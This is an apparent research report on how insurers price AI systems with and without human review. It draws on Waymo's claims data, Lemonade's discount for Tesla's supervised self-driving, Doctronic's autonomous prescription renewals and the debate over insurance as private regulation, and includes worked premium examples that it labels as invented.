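The trial halved the number of human readers for most scans without making the results worse. If an insurer had required two radiologists for every scan, it would have added a lot of work and probably prevented no claims. But a radiologist still read every scan. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide where to reduce human review, and doesn't show what would happen without any.

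Concentrating human review on the cases an AI rates riskiest also has a limit, because the AI gives some dangerous cases lower scores. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the older one, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of those missed cancers would therefore not have gone to a second reader. An accounting firm that reviews only the answers its AI marks as doubtful faces the same problem, since the most dangerous errors may be in the answers the AI doesn't mark.

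### Has any insurer published a discount for human review?

As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have published a figure for how much human review of AI output lowers a premium or how much its absence raises one.

The closest public figure to a premium discount for human sign-off comes from Kovrr, a software company. Its *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* offers the discount to businesses that use its product to track their AI systems and suppliers, assess compliance and model possible losses. A business could qualify without a person reviewing any output. The offer does not name an insurer or set a minimum discount.

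Other sources promise better terms but give no figures. Lior and Madhok's advice to document human oversight is one example. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms with strong controls to get better prices, and say that pricing models may come to reflect how well a firm governs its AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary published by OECD.AI, compares this to how car insurers consider a driver's history and a car's safety features. These sources generally group human review with staff training, usage policies and testing, so even if an insurer gave a firm 10% off for good governance, nobody could tell how much of that was for review.

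People in the industry are more cautious. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training company for financial advisers, said in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that insurers were starting to look for human-in-the-loop requirements in AI-assisted messages to clients, but could not confirm that AI governance was "a standardized or decisive underwriting criterion". Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM said in a Claims Journal article, republished by Carrier Management, that some insurers might charge an additional premium for AI risks instead of excluding them. That premium would apply whether or not anybody reviewed the AI's output.

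American insurers generally have to tell state regulators how they set prices, so a discount for human sign-off could appear in public rate filings. The Texas Department of Insurance lists filings that rating organisations and data companies have made for insurers to use. Entries from about 2024 to February 2026 include scores for how people drive, for driver assistance equipment in cars and for wildfire risk. None mentions human review of AI. However, the list has only one-line descriptions and omits individual insurers' own plans, and surplus lines insurers generally don't file rates. An insurer could therefore be giving a credit that the list doesn't show, or an underwriter could be lowering the price by judgement.

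To offer a credit for human review, insurers would need data like those behind the driving scores. A device in the car records how hard the driver brakes on every trip, and insurers can compare those records with a very large number of crashes. They lack such records for the review of AI output. The Lloyd's Market Association's survey considered only the losses AI might cause, not those it might prevent.

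Only a large insurer could collect enough data. Suppose that firms without review have one AI claim every 20 years on average, and that review would prevent 40% of them. An insurer would need to follow about 1,600 firms with review and 1,600 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. It would also have to ensure that the two groups were otherwise similar. Careful firms are more likely to review their AI's work and probably have fewer claims for other reasons, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of review.

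### An invented example: what is sign-off worth?

Without published figures, a calculation can at least show what a discount would depend on. All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI system produces 100,000 outputs a year, and five of them cause claims of $20,000 each, so expected losses are $100,000. The insurer sets its price so that losses are 60% of the premium:

premium = expected losses ÷ 0.6

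The premium is about $167,000. If a person reviews every output and catches two of the five errors, a slightly better rate than the tutors managed, three claims remain. Expected losses then fall to $60,000 and the premium to $100,000.

That is a 40% discount, but the $67,000 it saves would not cover the cost of the review. At three minutes per output, the review takes 5,000 hours a year, which costs $250,000 at $50 an hour. Even if the policy were free, the firm would save only $167,000.

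The result is worse if the reviewers also introduce errors into three correct answers, about one answer in 33,000, and those errors lead to claims. The firm then faces six claims, and its premium rises to $200,000. It would pay $33,000 more for insurance, on top of the cost of the reviewers.

Human review is more likely to be worthwhile when errors are more frequent or cause larger losses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this reasoning in a test of AI systems that check financial summaries written by AI. It treats a complete check as taking 27 minutes and a missed error as wasting 10 hours, so a complete check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the summaries (27/600 minutes) contain an error. In one part of the test, all 120 summaries were correct, so a reviewer would have found no errors.

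In the invented example, each three-minute review costs $2.50. Each claim it prevents saves $33,333 in premium, and the reviewer catches 40% of errors, so

break-even error rate = 2.50 ÷ (0.4 × 33,333) = 0.019%

The savings would cover the cost only if the firm had about 19 claims a year instead of five, or if it still had five but each cost at least $75,000. Bad tax advice can lose a client $400,000, well above that threshold, but a chatbot's wrong answer about delivery times would almost certainly cost less than $75,000.

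Firms can also review only the outputs that could do the most damage. Suppose that four of the five claims come from 10,000 high-value outputs. Reviewing only those costs $25,000 and prevents an average of 1.6 claims a year, which saves about $53,000 in premium. The firm saves about $28,000 overall, whereas it lost money when the same reviewers read everything. This assumes that the reviewers don't introduce errors into correct answers.

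Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 100,000 tasks a year, at three minutes per review, that difference would cost $24,000 annually. An insurer that set the same review quota for both systems would require too much review from one firm or too little from the other.

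### Would monitoring earn a bigger discount?

The example so far leaves out accumulation. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a flaw that causes 1,000 claims of $20,000. Those claims would total $20 million, so the flaw adds $200,000 to expected losses each year. If monitoring stops the flaw after 100 claims, it adds only $20,000.

Monitoring in this table means reading a random tenth of the outputs soon after the system sends them. The sign-off rows assume that reviewers don't recognise the flaw.

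| Arrangement | Expected losses | Premium | Cost of checking | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $300,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Sign-off that catches two errors | $260,000 | $433,000 | $250,000 | $683,000 |
| Sign-off that catches two errors and adds three | $320,000 | $533,000 | $250,000 | $783,000 |
| Monitoring without sign-off | $120,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |

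On these numbers, the insurer could justify a 60% discount for monitoring but only 13% for the better version of sign-off. Monitoring prevents none of the five ordinary claims, but its discount is larger because it limits the one event that could cost the insurer $20 million. The insurer would also need less capital for that event.

Reviewers who read everything could be expected to notice a common flaw sooner than people who read a tenth, but how much sooner depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer had a separate 40% chance of recognising the flaw, the chance of missing it ten times in a row would be only 0.6%, and sign-off would stop it almost at once, as long as the reviewers told somebody who could switch the system off. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. An error plausible enough to fool one accountant will probably fool the next, and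 someone approving answers one at a time may correct each without realising that the errors share a cause.

Monitoring has the same weakness. If monitors read a tenth of the outputs and have an independent 40% chance of recognising the flaw each time they see it, they have a 98% chance of catching it within the first 100 bad answers. But if the flaw fools all of them, they can read the entire sample and still miss it. They therefore also need other signals, such as client complaints and regular tests with known answers.

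The advantage of monitoring also depends on the 1% chance of the flaw, which nobody can estimate well. If the chance were 0.1%, monitoring would reduce the premium from $200,000 to $170,000. The firm would save $30,000 but spend $25,000 on monitoring, a net gain of only $5,000.

In practice, all these discounts would be smaller because the cost of issuing a policy and assessing the firm does not fall with the premium, though brokers' commissions may. In the first version of the example, expenses and the charge for uncertainty come to $67,000. If that amount stayed fixed when sign-off cut expected losses to $60,000, the premium would be $127,000, a discount of 24% instead of 40%.

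Instead of offering a discount, the insurer could refuse to cover unreviewed outputs. This costs the insurer little, because its customer pays the reviewers. In the example, the firm would have to spend $250,000 to prevent $40,000 of ordinary losses, and losses could rise if reviewers changed correct answers to wrong ones. An underwriter might still prefer sign-off because the reviewer can act as the liability sponge described earlier, but that makes a claim more familiar without making it cheaper. Refusing to cover firms that have no monitoring is easier to justify, since a single flaw could cost 40 times the annual premium.

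That argument assumes the insurer pays every claim in full. With an annual limit of $1 million, the flaw would exhaust the policy whether it caused 1,000 claims or 100. Monitoring would save $18 million that year, but all of the savings would go to the firm or its clients, so the insurer would have almost no reason to lower the premium.

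## What happens to prices where the autonomous system has fewer claims?

Driving is the easiest task on which to compare people with autonomous systems, because both cover millions of similar miles and most accidents are discovered immediately. Waymo's driverless taxis have had far fewer liability claims per mile than human drivers. But no operator of driverless vehicles appears to have published what it pays for insurance. The best-known discount for AI driving, from the American insurer Lemonade, applies to cars that still need a person watching the road.

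### Waymo's claims and crashes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Its first study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix (Waymo, 2023). According to Insurance Journal's *New Study Says Autonomous Vehicles Significantly Reduce BI/PD Claims* (2023), Swiss Re drew its human baseline from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private driving between 2016 and 2021, adjusted by zip code. Waymo had no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers, though the 76% figure was based on only about three claims.

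A larger study followed in 2024, covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims in that study.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
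|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |

The human totals are calculated from the published percentages. The ranges are 95% intervals that treat the human baseline as exact. Even at the unfavourable end of its range, Waymo had less than a third of the injury claims expected from human drivers.

Better equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo (2024) also compared its claims with those of drivers of 2018 to 2021 models with features such as automatic emergency braking. It still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

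Swiss Re and Waymo do not appear to have published a larger claims comparison since, so the newer figures are for crashes rather than claims. Waymo's safety page covers about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that, through March, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. These totals include crashes that were someone else's fault, for which Waymo's liability insurer would owe nothing.

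The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which an automated system was driving. The researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

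The average combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. An insurer that gave Waymo a 68% discount everywhere would charge about half of what it needed in San Francisco, assuming that crashes there cost the same whether Waymo or a human is driving.

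### How fair is the comparison?

Swiss Re knew how many claims human drivers had but had to estimate how far they had driven. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the 2023 study for relying on this estimate. An error in the estimate would change the size of Waymo's advantage but could hardly remove it, because human drivers would have to have driven about eight times as far as Swiss Re thought to cancel an 88% reduction.

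The roads also differ. Analysts cited by Quartz say Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A baseline matched by zip code could include a San Francisco resident's claim for a crash on a mountain road that no Waymo car has used. The mismatch can also favour human drivers, because motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city roads.

Reporting habits affect the crash studies more than the claims studies. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported, partly because drivers fear higher premiums. But driverless car companies had to report even minor incidents until a federal rule change took effect in 2025, after the period IIHS studied. The researchers corrected for this difference by judging each report, which leaves room for error. A liability claim depends less on the driver's honesty because the other party makes it. But that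 party may be quicker to claim against a wealthy company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo's driving look worse than it is.

Claims also take time to arrive and settle. Somebody with a back injury may not sue for a year or more, and a large share of a fast-growing fleet's miles are recent. One more injury claim from the 25.3 million miles would make the reduction 88% instead of 92%. The cost of the claims is even less certain, because two injuries are too few to give a reliable average and an insurer's estimate for an open claim may prove far too low.

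Waymo took part in the Swiss Re research, supplied its own claims and mileage, and benefits from a good result. The IIHS study only partly avoids this conflict of interest, because it also relied on mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, so although IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, it could not calculate how often either company's cars crashed.

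None of these weaknesses is large enough to make Waymo's cars look as risky overall as human drivers in the cities studied. But the evidence covers only one company's system, so an insurer would have no basis for offering a competitor's fleet the same price.

### What would a driverless fleet pay?

Premiums for driverless taxis and lorries would be the best test of whether insurance gets cheaper without a human driver. Large fleets usually negotiate their cover privately and may pay small losses themselves. A low premium could therefore mean that the fleet rarely crashes, or that its policy covers only losses above the first few million dollars.

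If the average property damage claim cost $6,000 and the average injury claim $30,000 (both invented figures), human drivers' claims over 25.3 million miles would cost roughly $1.2 million, or 4.7 cents a mile. Waymo's would cost $114,000, or less than half a cent a mile, which is about 90% less.

If the insurer also fears a software fault that would cause a $20 million loss once in a billion miles, that adds 2 cents a mile, and the reduction falls to about 48%. Waymo's record can't rule this out, because a fleet with such a fault would still have about a three in four chance of driving 271 million miles without the loss.

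Insurers have a standard way to decide how far to trust a short record, which they call credibility. In its classic form, as Jang sets it out,

estimated claim rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average of comparable risks

Z = miles driven ÷ (miles driven + K)

K is large when claim counts vary widely by chance, and small when the underlying risks differ from one another. As the fleet drives more miles, Z approaches 1 and the fleet's own record gets more weight.

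Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. The weights on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. Suppose a city has had four crashes per million miles and the average for all the cities is six. With a weight of 0.46, the estimate is about 5.1. With 0.12 it is about 5.8, so the city's good record barely lowers the price.

A driverless car's record is harder to use than a human driver's because each software release can change the risk and operators keep entering new cities. Miles driven in mid-2023 may be of little use in assessing the software of mid-2024. For a city with no record, Jang suggests drawing on data from the operator's other cities, human claims in similar areas, and claims involving the newest human-driven cars. Jang also proposes a way to measure how similar two cities are, but estimates that the advantage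 of using this measure would become detectable only with about twelve cities.

Crash reports are also a poor substitute for claims. Jang's data contain about 5.6 crashes per million miles, while the 2024 claims study found about 0.4 claims per million miles. The two sources cover different periods, but an insurer that treated every reported crash as a claim would charge many times too much.

### Lemonade's half-price miles

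Lemonade announced in January 2026 that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% when Tesla's Full Self-Driving was engaged. The discount started in Arizona, expanded to Oregon, and reached Colorado in June. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the offer to Teslas with older hardware, reportedly at a 30% discount.

The customer gives Lemonade access to the car's data, which record who or what drove each mile. Lemonade sets no minimum use of FSD, and cover and claims work the same way whether or not FSD is driving. The discount applies only to the per-mile charge, not to the base rate, which the customer owes even if the car never moves.

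Suppose the base rate is $60 a month, the manual rate is 6 cents a mile and the customer drives 1,000 miles in a month. Without FSD, the bill is $120. It falls to $102 (15% less) if FSD is engaged for 600 of those miles, and to $90 (25% less) if it is engaged for all 1,000. A customer who pays extra for FSD has to weigh that cost against the saving.

Lemonade bases its 50% discount for autonomous miles on Tesla's safety data, citing 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. If those figures are right, the discount roughly matches the overall reduction in crashes but is too large for highway miles, where Lemonade would collect 50% of the manual rate for 86% of the manual crash risk. Customers who mostly commute by highway would gain the most.

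Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it on clear days and take over in snow, FSD miles will have fewer crashes even if the system drives no better than they do. If a crash happens just after a driver takes over, the mile may count as manual even though FSD created the danger.

Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, says the discount is based on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's data. Lemonade does not appear to have published its own claims data for the two kinds of miles. Its car business is also small. Insurance Journal reported that in February 2026 it had about $187 million of premium in force, less than half as much as Lemonade's pet insurance. An insurer of that size may accept thin margins on one product to win customers, so the discount is weaker evidence of risk than the same discount from several large competitors would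 be.

Tesla also sells insurance, and says it charges customers less the more they use FSD. That makes it a second company willing to charge less for AI driving, but Tesla also makes the system and gains when people use it.

Both companies call the system "FSD (Supervised)" because the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Lemonade therefore compares a person driving alone with an AI driving under human supervision, and its price doesn't show what would happen without the person in the car.

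Removing the supervisor could raise or lower losses. An attentive driver may prevent a crash that the system would have caused, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the monotony of supervising leads to fatigue and that many drivers trust such systems too much. An insurer would need claims data for the same software on the same roads, with and without a supervising driver, to price the supervisor's effect on losses.

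Waymo might be able to supply a comparison of supervised and unsupervised driving, because it has operated with and without safety drivers. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes under supervision but doesn't give the number of supervised miles. Even with that number, a simple comparison would mislead if safety drivers spent more time on new software and unfamiliar streets.

### Where the liability goes

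A cheaper motor policy doesn't always mean cheaper insurance overall. When a person drives carelessly, the injured party claims against that person, and the motor insurer pays. When a driverless taxi injures someone, the passenger hasn't been careless, so the injured party will claim against the company that operates the taxi or the one that made the driving system. Those companies buy fleet policies and products liability cover, and recover the cost through fares and car prices.

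Suppose a household pays $2,000 a year to insure a conventional car, then switches to a driverless one and its premium falls to $1,000. The manufacturer pays $700 a year per car for products liability cover and adds this to the car's price. The household's premium has halved, but its total cost has fallen by only 15%, to $1,700. If lawsuits over software raised the manufacturer's cost to $1,200, the total would be $2,200, more than the original premium, even with fewer crashes.

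That could happen because a claim against a manufacturer can be harder to resolve than a claim against a driver. Two motorists may argue over who ran a red light, but a case about a defective driving system may require engineers to argue over code, training data and what a safer design would have done. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates payment from that argument. The motor insurer pays the victim of a crash that an insured car caused while driving itself, and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible.

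Liability is almost unchanged under Lemonade's product. The owner remains the supervising driver, and Lemonade handles a crash in the usual way. If FSD was defective, Lemonade could try to recover its payment from Tesla, though it might be reluctant to sue the company that supplies the data behind its prices.

Some of the premium is also unrelated to who drives. Recamara cites an average premium of $4,149 a year for Teslas, against $2,513 for all vehicles, and attributes the difference mainly to expensive repairs. Sensors may need recalibrating after even a minor collision. Driverless taxis carry more sensors, so even if they crash less often, each repair could cost their owners more. The Swiss Re studies covered damage to other people's property, so they do not measure that cost.

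Some claims can also become uninsured if liability passes to a software supplier whose policy excludes AI losses. The supplier must then pay what a motor insurer used to cover. If it can't afford to, the injured person may receive less, even though the crash rate is lower.

### Prescriptions that no doctor approves

In Utah, an insurer covers an AI system that renews prescriptions without human approval of each one. Outside driving, insurers rarely cover AI systems that make professional decisions this way. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system under an agreement that relaxes some state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the pilot to routine renewals that follow medical guidelines.

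A patient asks the system for a renewal. If the request passes its checks, the system sends the order to a pharmacy, typically for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Medical Economics (2026). Unusual or uncertain cases go to a human clinician. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After that, the system renews prescriptions in the category autonomously, and Doctronic monitors it by sampling 10% of the cases for safety, Fortune (2026) reports.

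IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic's malpractice policy explicitly covers the AI system. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also mentions malpractice insurance and confirms that a doctor does not have to approve each renewal. The company does not appear to have published the premium, the limit, or what a doctor would pay to insure the same work. None of these accounts attributes the 250-case rule to the insurer. The policy is therefore evidence that an insurer will cover autonomous medical decisions, but it does not show that the insurer charges less for them.

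The initial review can catch a common fault but not a rare one. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Most errors would never lead to a claim, so an insurer can learn even less about losses from this batch. Random sampling helps more as volume grows. After 100,000 renewals, a 10% sample would contain 10,000 cases, enough to reveal an error that affects one patient in 1,000, provided the reviewers can recognise it.

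Doctronic says its system agreed with doctors 99.2% of the time in a study of treatment plans. The system was not necessarily wrong in the remaining 0.8%, since the doctor may have been wrong in some of those cases. Even when they agreed, the doctor and the system could both have missed the same dangerous drug interaction.

The human baseline is also uncertain. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to use the patient's existing electronic health record. It weighed the benefits against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That standard is fair, because an insurer should compare the AI with actual doctors, not ideal ones. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, nevertheless urged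 Utah's Medical Licensing Board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight. Doctors have a professional interest in that outcome, but they also know which routine-looking renewals can hide a change in the patient's condition.

### When could human involvement cost extra?

An insurer would have grounds to charge more for human involvement if

expected losses with a person > expected losses without one + any extra charge for uncertainty

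In a sense, Lemonade already charges extra for human involvement, since its manual miles cost twice as much as FSD miles. But that surcharge is for driving, not for supervising the system. To justify a surcharge for supervision, an insurer would need evidence that the person makes the system's results worse, as reviewers did in some of the experiments described earlier.

To defend such a price, an insurer needs many comparable events, claims that arrive promptly, a system that changes little, a reliable record of human performance, and limits on how many losses one fault can cause. The table shows how well several uses meet these conditions.

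| Work | Comparable events | Prompt claims | Stable system | Human baseline | Limited accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes | Mostly | Between updates | Yes | Partly |
| Small refunds by an agent | Yes | Yes | If the firm controls updates | Often | Yes, with spending caps |
| Prescription renewals | If the pilot grows | Partly | Unclear | Weak | Partly |
| Tax and legal advice | Few | No | Rarely | Partly | No |

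Driverless taxis come closest to having enough data to measure the effect of oversight. In Swiss Re's baseline, human drivers have about three property damage claims per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an oversight arrangement halves this rate, an insurer would need about 16 million miles with the arrangement and 16 million without it. Waymo was driving roughly 16 million miles a month in spring 2026. Injury claims are rarer and would require about three times the distance.

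A serious software fault could affect the whole fleet, but crashes are easy to notice and the operator can take every car off the road, which limits the accumulation of losses better than in most office work. If several driverless fleets matched Waymo's record, competition would probably push their premiums down, and a fleet that kept human drivers would pay more than they do.

Insuring human drivers could become more expensive per mile even if they drove as well as before. Suppose people let the AI handle easy journeys and drove themselves in snow or heavy traffic. The miles they drove would be more dangerous on average, so insurers would charge more for each one. An underwriter who blamed the drivers for the whole increase would overestimate the savings from removing them.

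Small refunds by an AI agent also suit this kind of pricing, although they have attracted less attention than cars. A shop's agent might issue thousands a week under a $100 cap. The shop can compare the agent's mistakes with its employees' past mistakes, and usually finds an overpayment within weeks. If employees who overruled the agent caused more losses than they prevented, an insurer could charge extra for allowing employees to overrule it. However, many shops would bear such small losses themselves, so there might be little insurance to reprice.

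For prescription renewals, an insurer would first need enough volume to tell whether the AI leads to fewer claims than doctors do. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors' renewals led to one claim per 100,000. To detect that the AI halved that rate, the insurer would need about 4.7 million renewals by doctors and as many by the AI. It would also have to compare similar patients, because Doctronic sends its uncertain cases to clinicians. Those cases will be harder and may produce more claims even if the clinicians make better decisions than the AI would have made.

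Tax and legal advice is furthest from meeting the conditions. The accounting firm's 50,000 answers a year are hard to treat as one set of data, because a question about a late filing penalty has little in common with one about a cross-border inheritance. Clients may discover an error only when the tax authority investigates, by which time the firm has probably changed its model. Past errors-and-omissions claims give the insurer a rough baseline for human accountants, but it usually doesn't know how many answers those accountants gave, so it can't calculate a rate of claims per answer. The system could also apply one wrong rule to hundreds of clients before anybody complained.

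An insurer could start with a narrower part of that work, such as standard tax returns for employees with one job. These returns are similar, software can test many of them against known answers, and the firm can freeze the model for the filing season. If returns that accountants altered produced more claims than comparable returns they left alone, the insurer would have a reason to charge for the alterations, but it would first have to check that the accountants had not just altered the hardest returns.

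## Can insurers make firms keep humans in charge?

An insurer can make a firm keep people reviewing its AI system's work only if the firm needs the insurance, cannot buy it elsewhere without that requirement, and would lose more by going without cover than it would save by dropping the reviewers. The insurer must also be able to check that the reviews take place. Few firms and insurers now meet all these conditions. Insurers have made other industries safer, but their best-known successes involve precautions that an inspector can see.

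### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of a safety regulator's work. Insurers gather data on losses, set safety requirements, charge risky customers more and refuse to cover the riskiest. They have a motive to do this because, once they have sold a policy, they keep the money they would have paid out on any claim they prevent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews this theory and the dispute that followed.

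Insurers have influenced safety practices before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS notes that state and local governments almost always adopt such private model codes. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still. This is the most relevant precedent for human review because the insurers influenced daily conduct rather than the design of a building or a car.

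But moral hazard works in the opposite direction, so an insurer improves safety only if its efforts outweigh that effect. Suppose the accounting firm would review 60% of its AI system's answers without insurance but only 30% with it. If the insurer then persuaded the firm to review 50%, clients would still be less protected than if the firm had never bought a policy.

Trout expects insurers to do the most good where a catastrophe would hurt strangers. He expects them to do less where a firm's own customers suffer small losses, because those customers can already punish the firm by leaving. Wrong tax answers mostly cause this second kind of harm, so even on this fairly hopeful theory, insurers have limited room to improve on what clients and courts already make accountants do. Trout now works for AIUC but finished the research before joining.

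Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the main doubts in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have failed to curb moral hazard or coordinate with one another, and have underpriced risks to win customers. Some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

That last problem is serious for human review. A liability insurer pays for successful claims, not for harm as such, and it can reduce claims by making its customers harder to sue. Trout cites research that found insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached those employers to avoid lawsuits. An insurer of accountants might similarly find that a well-documented approval costs less than a careful one and is almost as useful in court.

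### What cyber insurers achieved

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then reward companies that adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this never happened and probably won't happen with AI insurance either.

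Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security was unlikely to get a lower premium. Insurers did not predict the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

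Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, why insurers learned so little from the claims they paid. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and those lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use it in court. The insurer's files may therefore lack the facts needed to work out which safeguards prevent losses. An insurer of accountants would have the same difficulty if its files recorded a $400,000 loss but not whether anyone had read the AI's answer.

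Others think cyber insurers did much better. The OECD.AI commentary *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* says that insurers' requirements improved protection across whole industries and that companies with good security pay less for insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' nervousness in the 2010s. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a direct reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, reports that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on which controls to require.

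The hopeful accounts show convincingly that insurers helped make some precautions standard. Their evidence that this reduced losses is much weaker, because none of them compares similar companies with and without the requirements. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept claims well under control relative to premiums. But the ratio of claims to premiums, called the loss ratio, can improve while security gets worse. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $80 million in claims, its loss ratio is 80%. If it then doubles its prices, collects $200 million and pays $100 million in claims, the ratio falls to 50%, although losses have grown by a quarter.

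Multi-factor authentication is also unusually easy to require. It works in much the same way at every company, and software can often detect whether it is on, whereas no scan can detect whether an accountant was paying attention.

Trout also argues that even crude pricing is useful, because premiums that rise with the amount of AI a company uses discourage excessive use even when the insurer knows nothing about the company's precautions. That may be right for the overall level of risk, but such premiums give a firm no new reason to have people check the AI it does use. A firm that pays a flat charge for every AI answer pays the same whether or not an accountant reads it.

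### Will a bigger market help?

Abraham has doubts about regulation by insurance, as noted above, but is optimistic about the supply of insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that affirmative cover will grow the way cyber insurance did. They put American cyber insurance at $16.6 billion. Munich Re's estimate, given earlier, is lower, so the two probably count different things. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts to treat each kind of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind need not affect the others.

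CSIS objects mainly to the timing, since cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. AI insurance is starting small. *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025) cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, less than a third of Abraham and Sharkey's figure for American cyber insurance today.

Abraham and Sharkey could be right about the market while Schwarcz and Wolff are right about safety. Cyber insurance grew into a large business while, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, doing little for security. A thriving AI insurance market might even make human review harder to enforce, because a firm that disliked one insurer's requirement could more easily find another insurer.

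### Would a firm keep its reviewers to keep its cover?

Suppose an insurer tells the accounting firm that it will cover only answers an accountant has reviewed. This puts pressure on the firm only if it needs the cover. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited, and gives the example of the 2012 sanctions that cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload. But the accounting firm can keep using an uninsured chatbot unless a client, a lender or a regulator demands proof of cover.

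Businesses want AI insurance. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports the full results of the Geneva Association survey that Armilla cites, which had 600 respondents in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% of respondents said they needed AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Over half named cybersecurity as a concern, ahead of liability to clients and suppliers. Demand was strongest at medium-sized and large companies, and in technology and finance.

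These are statements of intent, collected for an association of insurance chief executives. If the accounting firm pays $20,000 a year, a 10% increase would add only $2,000, which would hardly pay for an expert to examine how its accountants review tax answers. Demand was also higher among companies with more exposure to AI risks and worse past failures. Jia and colleagues see this as a sign of adverse selection, and it gives insurers a good reason to inspect.

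Many companies also believe they are already covered. In 2024, UiPath's insurance director told Lior, whose interviews appear in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*, that the software company's liability policies had no AI exclusions and that it saw no value in buying more cover. AI exclusions have spread since then, so some companies that said this in 2024 would now answer differently.

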